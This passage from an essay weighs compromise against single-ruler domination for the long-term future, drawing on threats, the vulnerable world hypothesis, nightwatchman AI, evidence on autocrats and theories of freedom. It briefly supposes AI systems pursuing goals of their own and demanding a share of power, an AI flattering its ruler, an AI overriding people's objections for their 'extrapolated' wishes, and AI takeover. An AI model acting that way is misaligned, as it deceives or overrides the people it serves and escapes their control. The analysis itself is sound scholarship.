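| Is there a ceiling on value? | How goods and bads combine | Do bads weigh much more? | Is a mostly great future likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jointly | No | Yes |
| Yes | Jointly | Yes | No |
| Yes | Separately | Yes or no | No |
| No | Added without a limit | No | Uncertain, and unlikely if linear views clash |
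| No | Added without a limit | Yes | No |

The separate method gives such a bad result because a large civilisation would probably reach both limits. If the limit on bads is at least as large as the limit on goods, the total is zero at best. If bads have no limit, the total is probably negative. Without threats, compromise fell short only on linear views, so threats change the result on most of the views MacAskill and Moorhouse consider.

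Joint counting is the only method that tolerates threats well, but Forethought finds one of its implications hard to believe and considers separate counting more natural. A future might contain a million galaxies of bads, a million galaxies of goods that exactly balance them, and one star with a common-sense utopia. Under joint counting, that whole future would be mostly great if the utopia would be mostly great by itself.

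But separate counting doesn't favour every kind of domination. If a utopia around one star achieves half the maximum value from goods, then one star system's worth of bads does half the maximum damage, assuming the two limits are equal. A ruler who filled the universe with happy people but overlooked one miserable star system would lose half the value. By this method, the best ruler might be a member of group A who made one unit pleasant and left the other 99 empty.

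### Technologies that could devastate the world

Some people would cause a disaster without wanting anything in return. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been technologies with beneficial or mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that people could instead have made one by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In that case, hundreds of cities might be lost even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy one.

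The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade.

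Weapons that are easy to make are only one kind of vulnerability. A new technology might give states a strong reason to strike first, as nuclear weapons would have if submarines had been easy to track. Many people might each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as they would if the climate were far more sensitive to emissions. An experiment might also go wrong in a way nobody foresaw.

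Bostrom doubts that the world could stop all invention or change everyone's motives. He thinks the general solution would be extremely effective policing together with strong global governance. The policing would have to prevent attacks, because the threat of punishment would not deter attackers who don't mind getting caught. In his most intrusive example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems look for suspicious activity, and officers intervene before an attack. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

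The danger from easily built weapons is a reason for central authority, but not necessarily for domination. Bostrom says either a dominant superpower or powerful multilateral institutions could provide the necessary governance. The policing has to suppress only what a very large majority strongly opposes, so it could leave most value systems alone. Domination alone wouldn't make these weapons safe, because the ruler would still have to watch everyone who could build one.

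Speed is a better argument for a dominant power. The Cold War superpowers failed to get rid of most of their nuclear weapons despite decades of obvious danger, and the world might have only hours or days to react after the discovery of a weapon that is easy to make. A dominant power could impose controls without negotiating, while a compromise would need its institutions in place beforehand, including surveillance that a future tyrant could use. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. He treats the case for stronger control as roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and doesn't say whether that case outweighs the dangers of control.

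### Giving everyone powerful AI

AI that could invent weapons might make black balls much more common. A society can learn to live with guns because a gun gives its owner a fixed amount of power. But an AI system that designs new weapons and better AI systems gives its owner power that keeps changing, so perhaps no balance between owners would last. The first person to use such a system ruthlessly might win. Defenders would have to prepare for every kind of attack, because an attacker would need only one to work.

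Monitoring every laboratory, factory and data centre might prevent this, but the monitors would then have the concentrated power that wide access was meant to avoid. Giving the public weaker systems and a few guardians stronger ones may not help either, because the guardians could turn their advantage against the public. If this is right, the world is safer when fewer people control the strongest systems, and perhaps safest if nobody builds them yet.

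The main reply is that defences improve too. As people learn to engineer viruses at home, others learn to cure them faster, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. Larger weapons, such as diverted asteroids, are easier for well-equipped defenders to detect. Ordinary people would then use their AI mostly to look after themselves and resist abuse, and would still be unable to cause worldwide destruction.

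This reply works only if defence wins in every field, including undiscovered ones. A single exception would be enough for the pessimistic argument if a small group could find and use it before better-equipped defenders could prepare. Nobody knows whether such an exception exists. But a rule that restricts the most dangerous systems doesn't have to determine what people use their resources for, so groups B and C could keep their shares of the universe without having the means to destroy it.

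### Racing for unclaimed space

If anyone may keep whatever they reach first, groups have a reason to use up resources to arrive sooner. In a standard economic model, each rival's share of a prize equals its share of the total spending on the contest. Two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value, so together they waste half of it, and ten equal rivals waste nine tenths.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that a race in space could also favour "locust" values, whose holders want only to acquire and consume, but says it is unclear how much a race would waste. Reaching high speeds may take relatively little energy. Sending a one-kilogram probe to each of 10 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. Getting within one part in a trillion of the speed of light would take about 116,000 times as much energy,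 still less than three months of the Sun's output. After a journey of a billion light years, these faster probes would arrive only about nine hours behind a beam of light, so going any faster would gain almost nothing. These figures leave out what it would take to slow down and to survive collisions with dust. Rivals could also waste far more by sending heavier probes or adding weapons.

If settled star systems are easy to defend, nobody may be able to stop one that tortures its inhabitants. A reckless system might also trigger vacuum decay and destroy its neighbours. Forethought cites Damon Binder, who estimates about a 25% chance that triggering it deliberately is physically possible. Even rare failures become likely across billions of galaxies. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming a place of enormous suffering, about 20 would.

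### The cost of becoming dominant

A single ruler has no rivals to race or threaten, but somebody first has to become the single ruler. Because the winner of that contest gets everything, each side has a reason to commit large resources and take enormous risks. Fear of an enemy's domination can also make people accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. In one of Bostrom's examples, the scientists building the first atomic bomb calculate a 1% chance that testing it will ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years to be sure. They would want to wait, but might go ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first.

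A power close to permanent supremacy also gives its rivals a reason to attack while they still can. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that the first group to start surrounding the Sun with energy collectors could have a good chance of a decisive advantage. That group might never need to fight, but only if its rivals didn't notice or couldn't stop it. To prevent domination, *How to make the future better* suggests developing advanced AI through a multilateral project, or giving democracies other than the United States a larger role in making computer chips, but it warns that such measures could worsen an arms race.

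With the three groups, dividing the universe and domination by a ruler who spared A's unit both scored 0.66 on average. If threats used 0.1% of resources and created bads with a weight of 100, they would lower the score for division to about 0.56. Domination would fall to the same level if the struggle for power had about a 15% chance of destroying everything. Expecting frequent threats and a peaceful takeover is therefore a reason to lean towards domination, while the opposite expectations favour compromise.

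A ruler who won the contest might then use repression to keep power. Bostrom warns that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If repression used 0.1% of resources and its victims' suffering had a weight of 100, the loss would equal that from the threats in the example. A commenter on *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism the worst atrocities in history, and attributes them more to unequal power than to fanaticism. A ruler with total surveillance might need less violence than past conquerors did, but the victims would have no way to make the ruler stop.

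### Rules that could prevent the losses

Many legal systems already punish extortion and refuse to enforce contracts signed under duress. However, Forethought notes that they don't rule out every threat to destroy value, perhaps because threats are hard to distinguish from moral trades. If Alice says she will mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, she is making a threat, but if she says she already planned to raise them cheaply for meat and offers not to for a price, she seems to be offering a moral trade. To tell which it is, a court would have to know what she would have done if Bob didn't exist.

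Banning cruelty itself would avoid this problem, because a court wouldn't need to know Alice's motives. But the ban would protect people only from the bads that the law recognised. If members of C thought that mocking their god was worse than torture, others could still threaten them with blasphemy. Groups that expected to gain from making threats might also refuse to accept the ban, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a system might not be stable.

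Groups could prevent races to claim space by agreeing on who gets what before anyone sets out. This would save the resources they would have spent racing, but it could make the inequalities of the time permanent. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to one such plan because the plan would turn the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into lasting property rights over space.

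Somebody would still have to enforce these rules, and a distant capital would be too slow. *Nautilus' Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* compares this to calling the police about a robbery and waiting three weeks for help. The wait between galaxies could be millions of years. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI system that would always be stronger than anyone in the colony. It would prevent theft of resources, the creation of enormous suffering and attempts to destroy the universe, and would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. It could also enforce trades between distant groups and perhaps collect taxes for shared goods. The inhabitants would govern themselves in other matters.

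The proposal deals with most of the dangers that make domination look attractive, but it creates new ones. A bad set of rules could become permanent, and a fault in identical nightwatchmen could affect every colony at once. Using several designs would reduce the danger of a shared fault but make it more likely that at least one design had a flaw. The surveillance would also reduce freedom and privacy. Forethought says it would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

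Whether the result is still a compromise depends on who controls the code. If most groups accept the code, can change it together and keep their own resources, the result is a strongly enforced compromise. Bostrom mentions surveillance systems that operate only when several independent parties give permission, and a similar rule could stop any one group from taking over the nightwatchmen. If one faction wrote the code or could change it alone, the nightwatchmen would be its army, even if it had not yet used them. Some people would lose under even the fairest version. For example, the rest of the universe would prevent a group that sincerely believed the wicked deserved endless punishment from building its hell anywhere.

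## Predicting how an unchallenged ruler would behave

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the ruler's values were fixed. Real rulers take advice, respond to pressure and change their minds, so the value of domination also depends on how a person would behave once nobody could challenge them. Judging from history, most people expect such a ruler to behave terribly, but some who have thought about one person ruling with the help of an obedient superintelligent AI are much more hopeful.

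### Reasons to expect a good ruler

The hopeful argument begins with the claim that most people wish others slightly more good than harm. Nearly all give something to strangers, though not much, and most are fond of children and pets. Powerful people may be somewhat worse than average, but even they rarely torment anyone for its own sake.

Optimists blame competition, scarcity and bad information for the cruelty of so many past rulers. Russian nobles lived off their serfs' labour, and some of the worst abuses came from nobles facing ruin. Leopold II of Belgium wanted rubber from the Congo. Monarchs who lost power risked torture and death, often along with their families, so they had a strong reason to crush rivals early. Many other deaths came from mistakes. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, a party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered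 that production collapsed in the following years.

A ruler with a loyal superintelligent AI and no rivals would face none of these pressures. They wouldn't need anyone's labour or land, they would have no reason to fear a rebellion, and their AI could tell them truthfully what each policy would do. Making everybody rich would take a tiny part of their resources. Over centuries of safety and reflection, they might also become kinder. They might still demand public praise, but most people would rather be remembered as a hero than as a villain if both were equally easy.

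Optimists who reason this way put the chance of good to very good results at 90–99%, and the chance of a terrible ruler at 1–10%. They stress that they are very uncertain, and would mostly prefer that nobody held such power. They defend such rule as less dangerous than giving many people AI systems that could each take over the world.

"Good" here means that most people living in that future, and most thoughtful people today, would approve of it. A ruler could meet that standard and satisfy the members of A while leaving B and C almost nothing.

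The two ranges also add up to 100%, which leaves hardly any room for a mediocre future. Optimists doubt that anyone would choose a dull or empty universe and never reconsider. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that moral views would converge, which suggests that someone might.

### Whether a ruler would ever change course

The hopeful argument relies heavily on the ruler having a long time to reflect. If a ruler has a 1% chance each year of asking where they have gone wrong, they have about a 95% chance of asking within 300 years. But a ruler could do something that stops them from ever asking, such as altering their own mind or replacing an honest adviser with a flattering one. If the chance of that is 4% a year, the chance that they ask first is only 1 in 5, however long they live.

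Both rates are invented, but the first might be low, because people often examine their lives when something has gone wrong, and a ruler who can have any pleasure on request may never feel that anything has. Few people would expect a three-year-old to become the best version of themselves if they got whatever they asked for, never met a difficulty they didn't choose, and didn't mature unless they asked to. An adult ruler would start with far more knowledge and experience, but would have just as little pushing them to improve.

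Honest advice helps only if the ruler wants it. Optimists argue that a superintelligent AI would probably flatter its owner only if told to, and that remembering the order might be harder to live with than ordinary self-deception, which people mostly don't notice. But many past rulers surrounded themselves with people who agreed with them and seem to have been comfortable with it. Even an honest adviser has to choose which subjects to raise. It might truthfully tell the ruler that they would be happier if they studied Confucius, became a Christian or devoted themselves to everyone's welfare, and each suggestion could lead to a very different universe.

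Power may corrupt because of fear and competition, in which case complete security should cure the problem. Another possible explanation is that people behave decently largely because they depend on others with roughly equal power, who can criticise them, refuse to help them or leave. Complete security would remove those pressures too. Leopold II treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo was horrific, and Belgians had far more power over him. This example doesn't settle the matter, because the Congo also had rubber, which gave him a motive to exploit people there. If the second explanation is right, a small ruling group would be safer than one person, since its members would still depend on each other.

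Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested the effect of power by assigning it at random. In their first experiment, 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school became leaders and decided what they and their followers earned. By default, a leader earned slightly more than a follower. A leader could instead even out the earnings at a small cost, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from the followers. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and took 180 from their followers.

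| Leader's position | Chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% |
| One follower, four options | 59% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the leaders knew this before choosing. Selfish choices were still most common among leaders with a lot of power and high testosterone. Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

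Because the researchers assigned power at random, selfish people seeking it out can't explain the results. However, the fourth option was also more tempting, and when three followers shared a loss of 60 points, each lost only 20. The students could also use the money, whereas a ruler who owns everything may have little to gain by taking more from their subjects. The experiment is therefore a better guide to rulers with linear values, like the members of B and C.

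### The kind of person who wins

Even if most people would rule well, the person who gains sole power may be unusual. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed such traits to an extreme degree. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler ordered that the executions of people who had plotted to kill him be filmed.

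People with these traits may be unusually common among political, military and business leaders, because they crave power and some of the traits help them get it. Those with good self-control are probably the most dangerous, since they can hide these traits. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

A rough calculation shows how much selection could matter. Suppose 1 person in 100 would be a terrible ruler. If such people are no more likely than anyone else to gain absolute power, the chance of a terrible ruler is 1%. If they are ten times as likely, the chance is about 9%, and if they are fifty times as likely, about 34%. The optimists' range of 1–10% therefore allows for some selection, but not for a contest that strongly favours ruthless people.

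How the ruler gains power would affect this number a good deal. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that people fall so far short of their own moral standards that a person who used AI to seize the world might be worse than an AI that seized it for itself. A commenter on the essay adds that we should expect someone who has taken over to have much worse values than the average person. This applies most clearly to a violent coup. But people also gain power because others trust them, and a decent person might take control to keep it from somebody worse.

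A ruler may not improve after winning power. According to Althaus and Baumann, malevolent traits seem fairly stable over a person's life and have no established treatment. Optimists largely accept this about the worst people. They expect reflection to make a person's values more consistent, which is good if the person is mostly kind but very bad if they are mostly cruel.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the evidence linking leaders' personalities to long-term harm is fairly weak. Historians may find more signs of malevolence in leaders who did terrible things and overlook them in leaders who did good, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain more of the harm than personality. They also list people who rose within autocratic regimes and used their power relatively well, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Gorbachev.

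The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to transform the Chinese economy, led to a famine that shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Althaus and Baumann count the campaign among the great atrocities that involved malevolent leaders, while optimists attribute most deaths in such famines to incompetence and bad information. Both can be right, because officials hide bad news from a ruler they fear. An AI adviser wouldn't be afraid to report a famine, but the report would save nobody if the ruler didn't care.

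### Measuring how much rulers matter

Comparing economic growth under different leaders can be misleading, because countries often change leaders when their economies are in trouble. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times.

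The variance of changes in growth was 31% higher around the leaders' deaths. Jones and Olken calculated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. The figure was 2.1 points for autocrats, and they found no detectable effect for leaders of democracies. Autocrats had the strongest effects where there were no political parties or legislature. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year afterwards. In Mozambique, income shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986.

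Only about 22 of the deaths were in democracies, too few to rule out a modest effect there. The result for autocracies doesn't favour either side by itself, because growth was as likely to fall as to rise when a leader died. An autocrat seems to increase both the possible gains and the possible losses.

Jones and Olken also found that neither a leader's age nor their years in power predicted how growth changed after they died. If power steadily made rulers worse, growth should have improved most after the deaths of long-serving rulers, and if it made them better, growth should have declined most. The finding is weak evidence against both theories of how power changes people, though economic growth is a crude measure of character. Optimists can also argue that none of these leaders was ever fully secure.

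Later work suggests that the gamble is a bad one. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) covers 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Significantly more autocrats oversaw unusually slow growth than chance would predict, but no more oversaw unusually fast growth. Most of the apparently successful autocrats had taken over economies that were already growing well, while growth fell after the unsuccessful ones took power. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, amassed a fortune of around $5 billion while the country's average income at least halved.

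*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) uses Europe's hereditary monarchs to separate a ruler's ability from the circumstances that brought them to power. Dynasties chose kings by birth, and centuries of marriage between relatives made some heirs less able than others almost at random. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, states did better under more able rulers, except where a parliament checked the ruler's power, in which case ability made no difference. A superintelligent adviser could make up for a ruler's lack of ability but not for the lack of a parliament, so the future would depend on what the ruler wanted.

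### Personal rule and rule through institutions

One group can dominate everyone else and still have rules that bind its own leader. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, distinguish personalist autocracies, where power belongs to one person or a small elite, from institutionalised ones, where a party, legislature or organised military limits the leader. Mobutu's Zaire was personalist, while Singapore under the People's Action Party is institutionalised.

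| Type of government | Average annual growth, 1961–2010 |
|---|---|
| Democracy | 2.40% |
| Institutionalised autocracy | 2.31% |
| Personalist autocracy | 1.37% |

After fifty years at these rates, an economy under an institutionalised autocracy would be about 59% larger than one of the same initial size under personal rule. Simple averages can't show that personal rule caused the difference, so Blattman and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, and each country's recent income. In the analyses where they found that autocracy reduced growth, the loss was concentrated in personalist regimes. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, notes in its summary that whether this loss appears depends on how researchers measure personalism. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, which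 uses data on more than 180 political units from as early as 1789, also finds higher growth in single-party autocracies than under personal rule.

Blattman and colleagues find evidence that some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict is responsible. Bad decisions may also play a part, since people who fear a ruler tell them what they want to hear, and rulers may choose loyal subordinates over competent ones.

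Some of these problems might not affect a ruler who controlled everything. Such a ruler wouldn't need private investors, would have no foreign enemies to fight, and could have AI that was both loyal and competent. The growth figures are therefore weak evidence about how this ruler would behave. The provision of public services is more relevant, because it depends on why a ruler would spend anything on their subjects.

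### A ruler who needs nobody

Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, uses a leader's need for supporters to explain public spending. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. This coalition may be just over half of all voters in a democracy, or a few generals and officials in an autocracy. Leaders can reward their supporters with private goods, such as money, or with public goods, such as roads and schools, which benefit everybody.

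Suppose a leader has $1 million to spend, and each essential supporter will stay loyal in return for benefits worth $50. Suppose also that each $10,000 spent on public goods is worth $1 to every resident. The leader can then keep every supporter loyal by spending $500,000 on public goods, however many supporters there are.

| Essential supporters | Cost of private rewards | Cost of public goods | Left over after the cheaper option |
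|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $50 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $500,000 | $995,000 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $1 million |

A selfish leader with a million essential supporters builds roads and schools because paying each supporter would cost too much, while one with a hundred pays them off and neglects everyone else. The theory can therefore explain decent government without assuming that leaders are decent, which makes it a strong argument for spreading power.

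A ruler who needed no supporters would not have to provide public goods to stay in power, or rob the public to pay cronies. Selectorate theory therefore predicts only that the ruler could spend everything as they liked, not whether they would govern well or badly.

Fear of revolution might give a ruler another reason to share. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson in which the poor threaten to revolt and the rich offer to share their wealth. The poor don't believe the offer, because the rich could withdraw it once the threat passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take back. Goldstein and Salib accept that if the risk of revolution fell to zero, elites would have no special reason to make such a deal.

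They doubt that it would fall to zero. New technology might give ordinary people more powerful weapons, and AI systems that kept a ruler in power might have goals of their own and demand a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is very reassuring for the ruler's human subjects. A ruler who feared an armed public would face the same insecurity that optimists blame for past cruelty. A ruler who depended on AI systems would have them as a winning coalition, but their goals might be very different from those of the people they helped to control.

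If the ruler needs nobody, the estimate depends on the chance of a terrible ruler and how much harm they would do. Suppose that chance is 5%, and that any other ruler would give A everything it wants. Domination is then worth 0.95 − 0.05*h* to members of A, where *h* is how bad the terrible future is compared with how good their best future is. That is 0.90 if *h* is 1, 0.45 if *h* is 10, and 0, the same as extinction, if *h* is 19.

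Members of B have much more to fear. If a good ruler gave them 1% of the resources they want, domination would be worth (0.95 × 0.01) − 0.05, or about −0.04, even if *h* were only 1 on their own scale, and that is worse than extinction. Trusting most people to be mildly kind is therefore a much better bet for someone who wants little from a ruler than for someone who wants most of the universe.

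## Judging the two futures by freedom

Suppose the members of A take that bet and win. The ruler makes everyone rich, interferes with nobody and stays kind for ever. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the ruler's subjects are free, because they mean different things by freedom.

### Three ideas of freedom

The most familiar idea of freedom is the one Isaiah Berlin called negative in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. People are free in this sense to the extent that others don't interfere with their choices. Berlin compared options to doors and argued that all of them have to be open, even those a person doesn't want to use, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. The kindly ruler has closed off none of the subjects' options, so they are free by this standard.

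In a 1997 book, the philosopher Philip Pettit revived a more demanding idea of freedom with roots in ancient Rome. He thinks people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, meaning a power to interfere at will that they cannot check. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he imagines a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them, so anyone who walks through does so by the doorkeeper's permission. The traditional example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. If freedom were only non-interference, this slave would become freer as he got better at flattery. By Pettit's standard, the ruler's subjects are unfree however well they live.

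Freedom can also mean the real capacity to live as one chooses, an idea associated with Amartya Sen, Martha Nussbaum and Philippe Van Parijs. A poor person can't get a spaceship in practice, even if nobody forbids it. The ruler's subjects can get one, so they seem free in this sense too. Pettit treats capacity as a precondition of freedom and adds that hungry or homeless people may have to accept whatever terms a richer person offers.

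| Future | Non-interference | No arbitrary power | Real capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kindly ruler makes everyone rich and leaves them alone | Free | Unfree | Free, if they want little |
| A prosperous federation has many laws, which its members control | Less free | Free | Largely free |
| Poor settlers live without any government | Free while others leave them alone | At the mercy of stronger neighbours | Unfree |

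The federation resembles another example in the encyclopedia, in which a colony neglected by its empire wins independence and then passes more laws than the empire had imposed. Its people become less free by Berlin's standard but freer by Pettit's.

The kindly ruler does less well on freedom if some subjects want more than a comfortable life. A member of B who wants to fill galaxies with flourishing minds needs far more than a fine house and a spaceship. If the ruler keeps the distant units, someone also has to interfere with B's members to stop them from settling there. A ruler can therefore control the whole universe without interfering with anyone only if nobody else wants much of it.

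Berlin also described a "positive" conception, on which freedom is self-mastery. A compulsive gambler may lack it even if nobody forces him to gamble. Berlin feared that rulers would use this idea to coerce people in the name of what those people "really" want. He granted that coercion might sometimes benefit a person, but held that it was still coercion. His warning also applies to an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes. If people object now, the AI is overriding them, even if they might later be glad of the result.

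### Objections to Pettit

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom as non-interference can explain what is wrong with arbitrary power, provided we count combinations of actions as well as single ones. Suppose a master will lock up a slave tomorrow if he speaks his mind today. The slave can speak today or take a walk tomorrow, but not both, so the threat has reduced his freedom before the master does anything. Moen's *The Republican Dilemma* (2020) uses the same reasoning to answer the point about flattery. A slave who may eat an apple only after grovelling was already free to grovel and then eat it, so grovelling gives him no new freedom.

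The two accounts can still differ if the master would never interfere, whatever the slave did. Moen accepts that, by Carter and Kramer's measure, such a slave might have more overall freedom than a very poor citizen. Lovett and Pettit (2019) hold in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that he remains unfree because he depends on the master's continued goodwill.

Over the long run, the dispute between the two accounts of freedom makes little difference for most rulers. If a ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of turning on their subjects, the chance that they never do so in 10,000 years is about 37%. Both accounts would count heavily against a risk that large. They disagree about a ruler who could turn on their subjects at any time but never will.

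Another objection is that people can suffer under rules that nobody can bend. If a community regulated every detail of its members' lives, strictly by published procedures, nobody there would have arbitrary power, but few people would want to live there. Pettit first replied that rules can limit people's chances to use their freedom without putting them under anyone's control. He now also says that free people need a broad range of protected choices, which a society fails to provide if it restricts the range unnecessarily. Other defenders treat non-interference as a separate good. These replies are reasonable, but they mean that removing arbitrary power is not enough to make a future free in every sense people care about.

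Critics also point to parents, who have a great deal of arbitrary power over their children in a relationship that most people value. The encyclopedia replies that the relationship is valuable as a whole, but not because of the arbitrary power in it, and that giving children legal rights improved it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had tentatively suggested that a future economy might have AI systems hand out resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) likens this to a parent's control over a child and finds it close to benevolent dictatorship. Its author, who works on AI safety, would rather rely on checks and balances than on having a good person or a good AI in charge. Unlike a ruler's power over subjects, a parent's power also normally ends when the child grows up.

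Thomas Simpson's objection bears more directly on compromise. On Pettit's view, the law protects individuals and the people control the state that enforces it. But a people strong enough to control a state could overpower any individual, so Simpson concludes that everyone is always under someone's power. Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park. Any two of her neighbours are strong enough to overpower her together, but even two who wanted to wouldn't yet have the ability unless they knew this about each other and had a plan. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South a century ago all knew that they would back whoever told a black customer to leave, so they had power over him even if nobody spoke.

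Groups in a compromise may be more like the café customers than the neighbours. The members of A hold 60% of the power, know what they all want and probably have leaders. They could override B and C whenever they chose, unless the terms of the compromise prevented it, for example by dividing powers or giving each group a veto over changes to its own share. People with no share are even worse off. Lovett and Pettit describe a slave with three masters, any two of whom could control him by acting together. If two are ready to do so whenever they wish, he is unfree, even though no single master can control him. A few magnates who divided up space could leave everyone else in the slave's position.

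### Communities that people can leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) describes a future in which people do not have to agree about how to live. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and doubts that one kind of society could be best for all of them. In his utopia, people form whatever communities they like, and nobody may force their own vision on others. A community can ban books, restrict sex or make its members share everything equally, although a government could not rightly impose such rules on everyone. Nozick considers these rules acceptable within a community because its members joined freely and can leave. A central authority stops communities from invading each other, settles their disputes and enforces members' right to leave.

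Nozick thinks the framework suits nearly everyone except "imperialistic" utopians, who would force all people into one pattern. "Missionary" utopians, who want to persuade everybody, can accept it, and so can "existential" ones, who only want their own pattern to exist somewhere. B fits less easily because the framework can't accommodate every view about how much to own, and B's members want as much of the universe as possible, even though they needn't force anybody to live in a particular way.

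Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) explains that in the thought experiment behind the framework, people can leave a world or create a new one without giving anything up. People who leave real communities give up a lot. Suppose a woman's life in her community is worth 100 to her, the best alternative is worth 90, and she would lose 30 in friends, property and travel by moving. Leaving would bring her down to 60, so her leaders can make her life 40% worse before she has a reason to go. Nozick recognises that telling a person to leave is harsher than telling them not to join, especially after they have settled in. He suggests that people who join a community could insist on a contract that entitles them to compensation if the community changes.

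If every star already has an owner, contracts won't help unless the groups keep some places empty for people who leave. If A, B and C reserved one of their 100 units, B and C would lose only about 1% of what they have to divide. Because galaxies are so far apart, each region would need its own reserve.

Children raised in a community never chose to join it. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* raises the danger that parents in isolated communities will mistreat their children. Nozick says children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but also that their community may think it vital that they don't. He does not resolve this conflict. A right to leave is little use to someone who has never heard of anywhere else, so a serious version of Nozick's framework would have to guarantee some outside education, even where that threatened a community's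 survival.

Designed beings are a harder case because they might know all about the alternatives and still not want them. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, which applies Nozick's framework to the far future, warns that states could manufacture members with no desire to leave, who might never go even if they were always free to. Berlin's point about the prisoner shows why contentment doesn't prove that people are free, but it doesn't settle this case, because these members really could leave. The problem seems to be who chose their desires, as with the electorate designed to share its founder's views.

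All parents influence their children's desires, so the objection has to be about how much control the designers have and how few of them there are. Nozick prefers to leave the genetic design of people to a "genetic supermarket", in which parents choose separately and no central decision fixes what humans will be like. That would spread the power to design people across society, but it would not help much inside a community whose parents all want the same kind of child.

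Somebody also has to enforce the right to leave. Nozick gives several cases that a simple rule would not cover:

- A community paid for a man's education on the understanding that he would use his skills there.
- Someone who leaves would abandon a family.
- A departing member wants to take property along.
- The person at the gate has committed a crime and is trying to avoid punishment.

The enforcer would need the authority to judge such cases and open any community's gates, which would give it power over everyone. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas objects that the state Nozick relies on would spoil the framework. Nozick leaves the problem of controlling the enforcer to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances.

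A weak enforcer creates the opposite danger. Ramsahoye's article describes a "symmetry problem" in which closed borders and filtered information can protect a community from a more aggressive culture, but also trap its members and keep out new moral ideas. Ramsahoye would allow carefully targeted, non-violent intervention against regimes that use their independence to hold people captive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports that Nozick, in a later book, held that a society should compel its members only to respect each other's negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked. An enforcer limited to protecting those rights would be easier to control, but it might do nothing for a child whose parents kept the outside world secret.

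### How a compromise can make people less free

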